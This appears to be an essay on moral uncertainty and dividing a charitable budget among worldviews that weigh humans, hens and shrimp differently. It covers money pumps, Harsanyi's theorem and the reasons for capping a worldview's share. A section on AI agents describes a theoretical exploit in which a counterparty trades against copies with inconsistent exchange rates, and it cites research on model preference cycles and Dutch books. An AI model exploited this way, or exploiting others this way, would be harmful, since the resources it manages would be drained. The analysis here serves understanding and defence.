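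Ecoffet and Lehman hope that agents will eventually revise their own credences. Overconfidence would be a serious problem for such an agent, and *Dropouts in Confidence*, by Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, cites evidence that language models tend to be overconfident. If an AI were 99% sure of the human-centric view, all other views would share 1% of the seats in its parliament. The same concern applies to choosing a method for handling moral uncertainty. *MET* (2026) prompts a model to select its own method from a list that includes following one framework, maximizing expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. As the three-view example shows, that choice can move the whole budget from nets to shrimp.

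Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents under many different credences, so that an operator could change the credences later without retraining. This makes mistakes easier to correct. It also lets whoever controls the credences remove a view's influence immediately, so a fixed share for animals would be only as secure as the rules about who may change it.

Someone also has to decide whether a delegate represents its view well. The Uehiro Oxford Institute raises this question about the characters in Zohny's debates and suggests a form of peer review. Reviewers of an animal-inclusive delegate could start with simple tests, such as whether its score for a plan falls when the number of caged hens rises from 100 to 100,000.

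## Whether an agent that splits its resources is coherent

An agent that gives each view a fixed share of its resources can make a series of choices that is worse, on every view it holds, than another series it could have made. In this section, an agent is coherent if it never does this.

Suppose a donor has $100 a year and always spends half on humans and half on hens. A dollar helps one human in either year, but it helps 10 hens in the first year and 1,000 in the second. If the donor moved $1 from hens to humans in the first year and $1 from humans to hens in the second, they would help the same number of humans and 990 more hens (1,000 − 10). Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that is better for at least one party and worse for none. If the donor instead moved $2 to humans in the first year and still moved $1 to hens in the second, they would help one more human and 980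 more hens.

| Plan | Humans helped | Hens helped |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for each group in both years | 100 | 50,500 |
| $100 for humans in year one, $100 for hens in year two | 100 | 100,000 |
| $100 for hens in both years | 0 | 101,000 |

The second plan spends as much on each group as the first but helps almost twice as many hens. A donor who fixes the shares year by year never considers it. A donor can avoid this waste without accepting swamping, since the third plan helps only 1% more hens than the second and no humans.

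### Sempere's argument and the replies

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere raised this problem for funders that give each cause a constant amount every year. He infers a funder's exchange rates from the grants it accepts and rejects. If a funder prefers 10 units of one good to 2 of another, and 3 units of the second to 5 of the first, then a unit of the first is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of the second. The next year's grants may imply a range that doesn't overlap. In the two-year case, spending the last hen dollar on hens in year one implies that a human is worth at most 10 hens, but spending the last human dollar on humans in year two implies that a human is worth at least 1,000.

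Sempere thinks a funder should estimate how much it values each cause relative to the others, then equalize marginal returns across causes and years. He accepts that such estimates are rudimentary for long-term causes, and that research to improve them could cost more than it was worth. But he guesses that better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

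In the comments on the forum version of Sempere's post, Richard Ngo replied that a funder with only one worldview has the same problem if its budget is constant each year. The remedy is to let each worldview save or borrow. If the donor saved the first year's $50 for hens and spent it in the second, 100,000 hens would benefit, as in the second plan. The yearly limit therefore causes the problem, and Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan partly avoided it by letting buckets hold money for later. But if a dollar helped 1,000 hens in the first year and 10 in the second, saving wouldn't help, and the hen bucket would have to borrow.

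Ngo worried that a funder might keep borrowing from the factory farming bucket to address risks from AI. Those risks might look more alarming every year under the AI worldview, and the funder would keep planning to repay the farming bucket when they looked less alarming. The buckets are supposed to protect the farming worldview in case the AI worldview is badly wrong, so the funder can't assume that the alarm will subside. Ngo suggested tying the AI worldview to concrete predictions about what would change how alarming the risks look, which would take a lot of new work.

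The two also disagreed about whether a single funder should have one exchange rate. Ngo saw diversification as a way to combine the preferences of several agents, and the result need not look like maximizing anything. Sempere replied that Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from one person, who would probably not want to pass up Pareto improvements. Ngo answered that one person can hold several worldviews. That is a good reason not to impose an exchange rate on those worldviews, but it doesn't justify the first plan in the table, which is no better than the second under any of them.

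Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from defining buckets by cause. Sempere imagined a world in which the only animal left was one koala, and the entire animal bucket would be spent on it. Michael St Jules replied that an animal-inclusive worldview also gives weight to humans, so its money would go to them once they became the better use of it. Open Philanthropy defined its 2018 buckets by worldview.

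Karthik Tadepalli defended steady budgets on the practical ground that organizations would struggle to survive if funding for animal welfare went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years instead. A steady budget can itself be good for hens, so the 990 hens in the example are an upper limit on what a real funder loses.

### Money pumps and dominated plans

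A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it where it started, but poorer. In the earlier parliament with three equal parties, nets beat hens, hens beat shrimp and shrimp beat nets, each by two votes to one. A trader could charge this parliament $1 to switch a grant from hens to nets, $1 to switch it to shrimp, and $1 to switch it back to hens. The parliament would then have the same grant as before and $3 less.

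A real lottery only slows the pump. If the parliament accepts each switch with probability two-thirds, the trader needs 4.5 offers on average to complete the circle. Separate buckets do better, because no bucket makes a trade that is worse by its own standard. They can miss gains, as in the two-year case, but a trader can't drain them this way. Nash bargaining gives the same protection if the disagreement point is the current grant, since any party can then refuse a switch.

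My Favorite Theory is also immune to such pumps, unless the favorite theory is itself vulnerable. Gustafsson, who defended it in 2014 with Olle Torpman, later found a related fault that requires only a change of mind, not a trader. In the case described earlier, a new argument will soon raise one of two equally credible theories to a credence of 0.6. An agent following My Favorite Theory then takes a risk worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other. The risk is worth 3.4 in expectation on each theory, while a safe option is worth 4 on both.

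It may seem contrived that the options depend on which theory the argument favors. Gustafsson therefore gives a version in which they don't. After the agent hears the argument, a coin toss decides which theory likes the risky option. That option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the safe one is worth 6 on both. My Favorite Theory takes the risk only when the coin and the argument favor the same theory. With a credence of 0.6 after the argument, this plan is worth

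0.6 × (7 + 6)/2 + 0.4 × (6 + 1)/2 = 5.3

on each theory, compared with 6 for always playing safe.

Gustafsson shows that the Borda count and variance normalization also fail in both cases. The table shows how the other methods handle the original case. It assumes that the agent applies each method to each choice separately and that money can be divided with constant returns.

| Method | Expected value on each theory |
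|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | 3.40 |
| Lottery by current credence | 3.64 |
| Nash bargaining, choice by choice | 3.64 |
| Buckets by current credence | 3.64 |
| Buckets fixed at 50–50 | 3.70 |
| MEC, with one unit equal on both theories | 4.00 |

Each theory assigns a 60% chance to the argument favoring it. When it does, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 on that theory. When it doesn't, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. Its expected value is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.64. Nash bargaining gives the same result from either the random dictator or the anti-utopia point, because the parties can do no better than a 60–40 lottery within a single choice. A parliament that only imagines the lottery and then follows the majority scores 3.4.

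Fixing the buckets at 50–50 ignores the new argument and still yields less than 4. Each party gains 1 from the risk when it is favored and loses 3 when it isn't, so both would prefer to give up the risk. Jenny had the same problem in the earlier example, where she bargained separately over a rescue and a donation and ended up with 0 on each of her theories instead of 9.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) avoids these problems as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories. Gustafsson thinks any such rate is arbitrary, but even an arbitrary one is enough to prevent dominated plans. He concludes that MEC may still be the best approach, unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory.

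### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that explains why a fixed exchange rate works. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls it the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. Harsanyi had individuals and a social planner in mind, but the theorem also applies to moral views and the agent who holds them. It makes three assumptions:

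- Each view ranks gambles by their expected value on that view.
- The agent also ranks gambles by expected value, on some scale of its own.
- The agent respects unanimity, so it follows the views whenever they all agree.

The agent's overall value for an option A must then be a weighted sum of the views' values,

V(A) = w₁V₁(A) + w₂V₂(A) + … + wₙVₙ(A)

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the same for every choice. Tolerating a few exceptions to unanimity would not change much, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an agent who nearly respects it must come close to a weighted sum.

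A single decision to split a budget can pass this test. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that if an agent can randomize between plans, every plan that leaves no Pareto improvement unused maximizes some weighted sum. In the three-view example, a donor who gives money to all three programs must value the last dollar in each equally. If the weights add up to 1, this means that

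w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 100 × (w₂ + w₃) = 5,000 × w₃ = 1

The weights are therefore 0.99 for the human-centric view, 0.0098 for the hen-inclusive view and 0.0002 for the shrimp-inclusive view. They differ greatly from the credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 because they have to cancel out the larger numbers on the animal-inclusive views.

With these weights, the 50–30–20 split is no better than any other split. If the shrimp program became 1% more effective, a coherent donor with the same weights would give it the whole budget. A donor who kept the 50–30–20 split would be using new weights, and could then miss trades like the one between years.

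The weights also imply an exchange rate between humans and shrimp. By the figures given earlier, saving a year of human life costs about $70, and a dollar gives 10,000 shrimp a less painful death. A donor who values the last dollar given to each cause equally therefore treats one year of human life as worth a less painful death for 700,000 shrimp. The donor may never have considered this number, and it would fall to 70,000 if a dollar reached only a tenth as many shrimp.

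Coherence alone does not determine the rate. Giving the shrimp-inclusive view a weight of 0.0002 is as coherent as giving it 0.2, so the theorem doesn't require a donor to accept swamping. Gustafsson makes a similar point against philosophers who hope to use the theorem to compare moral theories. Many different sets of overall judgments satisfy its assumptions, and each implies its own exchange rates.

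The theorem also assumes that all the views agree about probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails when they disagree. Worldviews may disagree about probabilities because they include beliefs about facts, such as whether shrimp can suffer.

Critch and Russell illustrate the failure with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it promises all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green cake to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that gave them equal weight after seeing the cake would always split it.

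Under the better policy, the weights shift toward whoever predicted correctly. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Similarly, a donor could give the shrimp-inclusive view a larger share of the money if an experiment came out as that view predicted. The shares would then follow evidence by a rule that was already acceptable on both views. Evidence would not shift the weights between views that make the same predictions, such as two that differ only over special obligations to humans.

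### Repairing the split

**Trade between buckets.** Each party can judge a trade by its own standard, so nobody has to decide how many hens equal a human. Multiplying every value on the hen-inclusive view by ten would not change which trades that party accepts, so trade alone does not reintroduce swamping.

The price is harder to justify. In the two-year case, both parties gain if the human side repays anything between 1 cent and $1 in the second year for each dollar it receives in the first. Sempere calls relative values set this way "dangling", because they can depend on how stubborn each side is. A rule such as Nash bargaining would set the price, but the donor would also need to forecast next year's opportunities and accept less steady funding. If buckets can borrow, the donor must limit their debts to keep the view with the most alarming claims from gradually taking over the budget.

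Kaczmarek and colleagues deliberately allow an agent to pass up some Pareto improvements. In their example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and could give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. The two options are equally good on his commonsense view, but he must donate on his utilitarian view. Keeping the commonsense share for the car is therefore worse on one view and better on neither. They allow it because they don't want George to have to give away all his spare money on the basis of a small credence in a demanding view. Their position passes the test of coherence used here, but would fail a stricter one that ruled out every missed Pareto improvement.

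The parties can bargain once over whole policies, each of which specifies what the agent will do in every situation that might arise. This solves Gustafsson's case, because two equal parties would agree in advance to always choose the safe option. It also lets the parties plan what to do if they get good news.

Suppose a donor has equal credence in a human-centric view and a shrimp-inclusive view, and a dollar for shrimp will prove to be worth either 5,000 or 50,000 on the second view, with equal probability. This example ignores the small value of nets on that view. If each party always spends half the budget, the shrimp-inclusive party expects 13,750 per dollar of the total budget. If the donor would spend nothing without a deal, the Nash solution is to spend the whole budget on shrimp when the higher figure is right and on nets when the lower one is. The human-centric party still expects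 half the money, and the shrimp-inclusive party expects 25,000 per dollar of the total budget.

Swamping returns in one of the two situations, although the human-centric party agreed to it and is compensated in the other. The deal could guarantee nets a minimum share, but this would reduce the expected gains. The greater danger is a situation the parties didn't foresee. Suppose they agree on a permanent exchange rate of 100 hens per human. In the two-year case, this produces the efficient plan, which funds humans in the first year and hens in the second. But if a dollar continued to help 1,000 hens in every later year, humans would never receive funding again.

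A deal made in advance helps only if the agent still follows it after the news arrives. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that resolute choice requires the agent to ignore new moral evidence and gives special authority to what the agent believed when making the plan. He also thinks options that are no longer available shouldn't affect what the agent ought to do now.

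A plan can partly answer the first objection by including instructions for responding to evidence, as the deal about shrimp does, but it can't cover an argument that nobody has thought of yet. A donor who promised 20% of the budget to shrimp welfare and later became 90% confident in the shrimp-inclusive view would have to break the promise or keep acting on a view they had largely abandoned. Resolute choice preserves a cap on a worldview's share even when the donor has good reason to lift it.

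### AI agents with many copies

An AI system can face the two-year problem many times a day, in many conversations at once. Suppose one copy values helping one human as much as helping 10 hens, and another values it as much as helping 1,000, because they have different budgets and opportunities. A counterparty could offer the first copy help for 20 hens in exchange for help for one human. It could then offer the second copy help for one human in exchange for help for 900 hens. Each copy would count its trade as a gain, but together they would have lost help for 880 hens without helping any more humans.

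This exploit is theoretical. It requires copies that trade across worldviews at local exchange rates and don't share their accounts. It would fail if the copies rejected every trade that left a bucket worse off by that bucket's own standard. No study described here has drained resources from an AI that divides them among moral views, but researchers have measured several of the inconsistencies that such an attack would use.

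In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items. In one set of questions, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete. Such cycles remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed, and no single ranking with random errors could explain them.

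A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts". On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But some models also seemed to have several rankings of the half-lives of isotopes, which is a question of fact, so the mixtures may reflect confusion as much as competing values. Unlike the views in a moral parliament, the rankings were also not weighted by credence.

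In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models for a related weakness. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of stock returns that can't both occur, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Someone who bet on each range separately and against the combination at those odds would profit whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit, as a share of the amount staked, ranged from about 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2.

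Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, much as different users would consult separate copies. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. The bets were hypothetical, so nobody lost money, but the study shows that exploitation is possible. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

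Models' price judgments can conflict in a similar way. If a model says someone would pay $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, it should also say that the second must be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large disagreements between the answers that persisted after averaging repeated responses. A developer who asked a model for an exchange rate between hens and humans could likewise get different rates depending on how they phrased the question.

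Research on negotiation comes closer to showing how such an agent could be exploited. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that more capable agents in simulated supply-chain negotiations are better at avoiding contracts that are irrational for them. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that simulates its opponent's replies before making an offer and adapts over repeated negotiations. A seller like this might learn that an AI has to spend its hen budget by the end of the year, and raise its prices in December. Letting the AI carry unspent money over within that budget would remove the pressure to buy.

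The method itself can also produce inconsistency, even in a single choice. *Accounting for Context* proves that an agent adjusting its credences separately for each action can choose an option that all its theories rank below another. A counterparty that could influence which forecasts such an agent considered reliable might be able to steer the agent toward options that none of its theories favored. Szabo and Modgil did not test such an attack.

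A developer could stop copies from trading against one another by giving them all the same exchange rates. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues for this kind of weighted sum in an AI that combines people's preferences, because the alternatives can lead to choices that are bad for everyone. But with common rates, a counterparty that convinced the system that its program helped an enormous number of shrimp could attract money from every copy's whole budget. Fixed budget shares would limit the loss to the share assigned to worldviews that count shrimp.

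## Principled and pragmatic reasons for capping a worldview's share

Some of the reasons people give for capping a worldview's share of a budget concern values or evidence, and others concern the running of a foundation. One way to sort them is to imagine a solitary donor with a large fortune but no staff, no other donors to attract and no reputation to protect. Reasons that would still apply to this donor are principled, and the rest are pragmatic.

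Open Philanthropy has given both principled and pragmatic reasons for capping a worldview's share, though its emphasis has changed. In 2016, Karnofsky relied mainly on diminishing returns, a hypothetical agreement between people with different values, and practical benefits. In a 2018 post, he called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" and said its intuitive appeal was probably misleading. Coefficient Giving now finds the argument from incommensurable values the most compelling, but acknowledges that it rests on a controversial philosophical stance.

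### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns can justify spreading money even for someone who only wants to maximize expected value. Plant distinguishes this from diversifying between worldviews, because someone certain of one moral theory would have the same reason to spread their money.

A footnote to the 2016 Open Philanthropy essay gives an example of a funder choosing among ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. In the example, giving a worldview ten times as much money does only twice as much good. Dividing the money evenly therefore produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best worldview produces 2 × 5 = 10.

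If the best worldview is 100 times as good as the others, the totals are 109 for spreading and 200 for concentrating. Concentrating does better whenever the best worldview is more than nine times as good. Estimates for small animals often imply much larger ratios, so the argument for spreading fails in the cases where animal numbers swamp everything else. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value.

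The funder could also choose a division between these extremes. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good, the ideal division gives 98.8% to the worldview that is 100 times as good and about 0.14% to each of the other nine, which get something only because returns diminish.

Another footnote in the Open Philanthropy essay allows for serious mistakes in the estimates. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but the funder has no idea which. The table extends the essay's example to larger apparent advantages and shows the average result.

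| Apparent advantage of the best worldview | Spread | Concentrate | Spread, with mistakes | Concentrate, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 | 10 | 1,011 | 208 |
| 100 times | 109 | 200 | 1,087 | 360 |
| 10,000 times | 10,009 | 20,000 | 9,007 | 16,200 |

With mistakes of this size, spreading money across worldviews does better than concentrating it until the best worldview looks about 1,000 times as good as the others. This holds only if the funder believes that a neglected worldview could be that valuable, and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. A funder who doesn't expect any of the human programs to turn out so much better than it looks would still concentrate on shrimp.

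The argument also depends on the size of the budget. Karnofsky did not think diversifying made sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, similarly argues that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grantmakers. He rejects risk aversion as a reason for splitting when other people's welfare is at stake.

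### Incommensurable values

According to Coefficient Giving, worldviews often have no shared scale, and even the value of saving a human life today can't provide one. Some people measure good by adding up the welfare of all sentient beings. Others care most about reciprocity and social bonds among people alive now, and may think that equating a hen's suffering with a person's misses what makes the person's suffering distinctively bad. The two groups disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much it matters.

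This reason applies fully to a donor acting alone. It also blocks swamping, because if there is no way to convert between the units of two views, a value of 5,000 on one is not larger than a value of 1 on the other. But it doesn't cover doubts about facts, such as whether shrimp can feel pain.

A donor who can't compare two views could still follow the more credible one or toss a coin, so incommensurability alone is not a reason to divide the money. A donor who sets fixed shares must also believe that a compromise is better than choosing one view. Open Philanthropy made this assumption when it treated the views as agents who should share the money fairly, which it described as a metaphor.

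### Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values negotiating before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up with a vast fortune will fund the causes most important to each of them until returns diminish.

They would sign because, on the earlier numbers, sharing gives each of them a better expected result. Suppose there are ten people, each equally likely to receive the whole fortune. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units of good, so each person expects 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units for their cause. If they agree to share, every cause gets 1 unit whoever wins. The winner's cause gets half as much as it would have, but each person's expected result is five times as good.

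Each person measures the result in their own units, so claiming that shrimp welfare is 10,000 times as valuable would not change the deal. This makes the argument more useful against swamping than the expected-value argument. But it still needs diminishing returns, because with constant returns a one in ten chance of 10 units is worth the same as 1 unit for certain, and risk-neutral people would have no reason to sign.

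A donor acting alone can use this argument, but only if they care about hypothetical agreements. Karnofsky thought giving such agreements some weight was a good general rule, especially for people with no reliable way to compare different kinds of good.

The result also depends on who takes part in the negotiation. Karnofsky's negotiators represent sets of values, and he mentioned in a footnote that these could include the values of animals. If every human, hen and shrimp took part instead, without knowing which of them they would be, most would expect to be shrimp. If shrimp can suffer, the participants would probably want most of the money to go to shrimp, so the allocation would again depend on animal numbers.

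### Fairness among views and fear of fanaticism

Plant writes that under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), one small part of a person can "bully" the rest into doing what it wants if it cares enough. But a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, so for a donor acting alone, fairness between views amounts to a preference for compromise.

Defenders of giving each worldview a share don't think every decision should be split. Plant considers a diner with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible. A plate of both meat and salad would be much worse than salad alone on the first view and barely better on the second. Plant would have the diner eat the salad and do something for the other view later, such as extra charity work.

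In a more extreme case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a rescuer at a flooded mine who divided the bricks between the two shafts would kill every giraffe and canary. Spending each view's share separately makes sense only when the projects don't interfere, as with malaria nets and hen campaigns.

Dividing a budget among worldviews in proportion to credence limits fanaticism. A view with a credence of 0.1% gets $1,000 of a $1 million budget, however high the stakes would be if it were true. But fanaticism is a weak reason to cap the shrimp-inclusive view in the three-view example, because without a cap, shrimp welfare would still get the whole budget even if the donor ignored every view with a credence below 1%.

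### Outlier opportunities

Open Philanthropy proposed another principle in 2018, which is that a funder should give up a modest and ordinary amount of good according to one worldview if that lets it do an unusually large amount according to another plausible one.

In its example, a funder has $100 million to allocate between hen campaigns and GiveWell's top charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-life-years per dollar, and the charities improve one human-life-year per $500. If a chicken-life-year counts for 0.5% as much as a human-life-year, a dollar spent on the campaigns is worth as much as improving 5 human-life-years, or 2,500 times as much as a dollar given to the charities.

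The funder then discovers that spending $1 million on a promising treatment for a rare disease would improve 2 million human-life-years. At 2 human-life-years per dollar, the treatment is 1,000 times as good as the other human programs but only 40% as good as the hen campaigns. A strict maximizer would turn it down, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

Funding the treatment lowers the total from 500 million human-life-years to 497 million, a loss of 0.6%. On the animal-inclusive view, the loss is a billion improved chicken-life-years out of 100 billion, or 1%. A funder who looks at the percentage may consider this loss modest, while one who looks at the number of hens may not.

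The solitary donor could accept this principle, but it supports exceptions rather than large fixed shares. Malaria nets at ordinary prices are not outliers, so in this example the other $99 million would still go to hens. Open Philanthropy suggested, on pragmatic grounds, that the first money spent on any worldview might also count as an outlier, because it pays for staff who can find the best grants and advise other donors.

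### Distrust of very large estimates

A donor can also cap a worldview's influence because arguments for extreme conclusions are often wrong. Karnofsky defended this approach in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person combines their best guesses in a single model and accepts its conclusion. In cluster thinking, they use several models and limit each one's influence according to its robustness, roughly the chance that its conclusion would survive more information and reflection. Under cluster thinking, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

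One reason to cap a worldview's share is that a single bad guess can ruin a long calculation. Karnofsky discusses an argument for having one's body frozen after death. The argument depends on ten steps, each given a probability of 50–80%. If one of those probabilities should have been 0.001%, the final figure is at least 50,000 times too high. Similarly, forecasters who combine several models would suspect a coding error if one model differed from the rest by a factor of 10 billion.

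He also imagines someone who knows they are drunk and is considering an argument for jumping from a height. A fixed limit on how far the argument can influence the decision is safer than just lowering the estimated benefit to allow for the alcohol, because the drunk person has to choose how much to lower it.

This reason applies to the solitary donor, who has no colleagues to catch mistakes. Unlike incommensurability, it also covers doubts about whether shrimp can suffer. But it supports a cap based on the quality of the evidence rather than the donor's credence, and the cap should rise as the evidence improves. The reason is also stronger against estimates for shrimp or soil animals than against the estimate for hens. Karnofsky considered the 2016 estimates for hens and nets reasonable and fairly well informed, though far from precise.

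GiveWell acknowledges a drawback of limits: they can give one charity's seemingly better management the same weight as another charity's goal being 200 billion times as important. Explicit calculations help correct people's tendency to underreact to the size of a problem. Karnofsky admits that he had resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, because he underestimated how much research supported them.

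### Reasons that depend on running an organization

The remaining reasons come from the practical benefits that Karnofsky listed in 2016. The last column of the table shows how much of each benefit still applies to a donor acting alone.

| Reason | Benefit to a foundation | Benefit to a solitary donor |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | Trained staff can expand a cause quickly if priorities change | Small, since unspent money can go to any cause |
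| Learning | Lessons from one cause improve work in another | Some |
| Credibility | Outsiders can see the values behind unusual grants | None |
| Recruiting | More people want to work there, and the work stays interesting | None |
| Other donors | The foundation can advise people with different worldviews | None |

Of the reasons for capping a worldview's share, the one that holds up best is that a donor can learn more by funding several causes. If a cause has a 10% chance of success, a donor who funds only that cause will probably see nothing work, even if the decision was sound. A donor who funds ten such causes has about a 65% chance of at least one success if the causes are independent, and so gets a better test of their judgment. Karnofsky thought this benefit was limited because a foundation makes few large bets and bases them on similar reasoning.

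Karnofsky valued the money for straightforward charity partly as a signal of good motives, which requires an audience. According to Open Philanthropy, other board members would have been more nervous about self-deception without that money. The solitary donor has the same worry, but could address it with a modest amount of plainly useful giving, without reserving a share for every worldview.

A foundation can have strong practical reasons to cap a worldview's share. Open Philanthropy feared that giving almost everything to animals would limit its influence on other philanthropists to a few very small fields. But a maximizer can take the benefits of diversifying into account too. Someone who cared only about shrimp should spend $1 million on bed nets if that attracted more than $1 million in extra money for shrimp, and should stop if it no longer did.

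### The case for maximizing

Suppose the donor in the three-view example splits $1 million in proportion to their credence in each view, so that $200,000 goes to shrimp. At 10,000 shrimp per dollar, the other $800,000 could have spared 8 billion shrimp a worse death. The donor thinks there is a 20% chance that those deaths matter. If they do, the donor has knowingly chosen not to prevent enormous suffering.

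Many people find it absurd to put shrimp ahead of children, but this is poor evidence that shrimp don't suffer, because people would probably feel the same way if shrimp did. The feeling may come from habit, or from the difficulty of imagining 8 billion of anything. A donor who adopts a cap only to avoid putting shrimp first has not found a mistake in the argument for doing so. Sempere objects that fixed shares are incoherent, thinks that even letting worldviews trade is a hack, and suspects that the whole approach has deeper problems.

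Incommensurability is the best reply to this argument. Maximizing also leaves serious harm in place if the donor is wrong. The three-bucket split puts $500,000 into nets, which averts about 120 deaths at GiveWell's figure of $4,100 per death averted, while MEC puts nothing into nets. A maximizer answers that the expected loss to shrimp is larger, but that requires an exchange rate between shrimp and children, which someone with the human-centric view may not accept.

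If the exchange rate is arbitrary, MEC lets an arbitrary choice direct the entire budget, which a cap prevents. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that someone torn between moral theories should look for the best compromise instead of the best gamble. The donor can then reject the calculation because of its unit of measurement, while still accepting that discomfort is no evidence about shrimp.

This defense works best for a human-centric view based on special obligations to people. If the doubt about hens versus shrimp is mostly factual, only distrust of the estimates supports a cap between them, and the donor should be ready to raise the cap. A consistent position might be to fix the split between humans and animals, keep the split between hens and shrimp provisional, and spend some of the money on research into shrimp sentience.

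Even the best defense of capping doesn't settle how large each worldview's share should be, because a reason to compromise between worldviews isn't by itself a reason to divide money in proportion to credence. Anyone who accepts MacAskill and colleagues' way of comparing human-centric and animal-inclusive views also has much less reason to cap either one.

### Which reasons apply to an AI

Fairness and prior agreement are stronger reasons to give each worldview a share when an AI system serves many people than when a donor acts alone, because the disagreement is then between real people. People who don't know whose values will guide the most powerful systems could all benefit from agreeing that no single worldview will control everything those systems do.

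Diminishing returns can also matter more for an AI than they seem to, because many copies may make the same choice. If a million copies each directed $1,000 to the same shrimp program, the program would receive $1 billion, far more than it could use well. Each copy would have to know the total to see the problem. A limit shared across copies would prevent this, but so would a maximizing rule that accounted for the total.

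There is especially strong reason to distrust large estimates when an AI makes them. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out. If training distorted an AI's values, the AI might also be unable to detect the distortion, like the drunk person in Karnofsky's example. A limit set in advance does not depend on the AI's assessment of its own reliability. Recruiting and morale are irrelevant to an AI, and its developer's reputation matters mainly to the developer.

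### Whether a cap protects animals

A cap on one worldview's share can guarantee a minimum for another. Suppose a funder has 90% credence in a human-centric view and 10% in an animal-inclusive one. Setting shares by credence gives animals 10% of the money, which is more than the nothing they would get under a majority vote but less than they might get under MEC, which could give them everything. Most people give nothing to animal charities, so switching to shares would usually increase funding for animals.

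A cap based on distrust of unusual arguments protects animals less. Cluster thinking often goes with what GiveWell calls "regression to normality", under which the more unusual a conclusion is, the more support it needs. Putting humans first is the normal view, so the case for helping shrimp would need stronger evidence than the case for bed nets.

A guaranteed share also protects only the funding for animals, so the rest of the budget can still harm them. Suppose a funder spends $95 on a food program that keeps one more hen in a cage for every dollar, and $5 on campaigns that free 11 hens per dollar. The campaigns free 55 hens, but the food program keeps 95 more in cages. To prevent this, the worldviews would have to make a deal, like the earlier trade between lentils and malaria nets.
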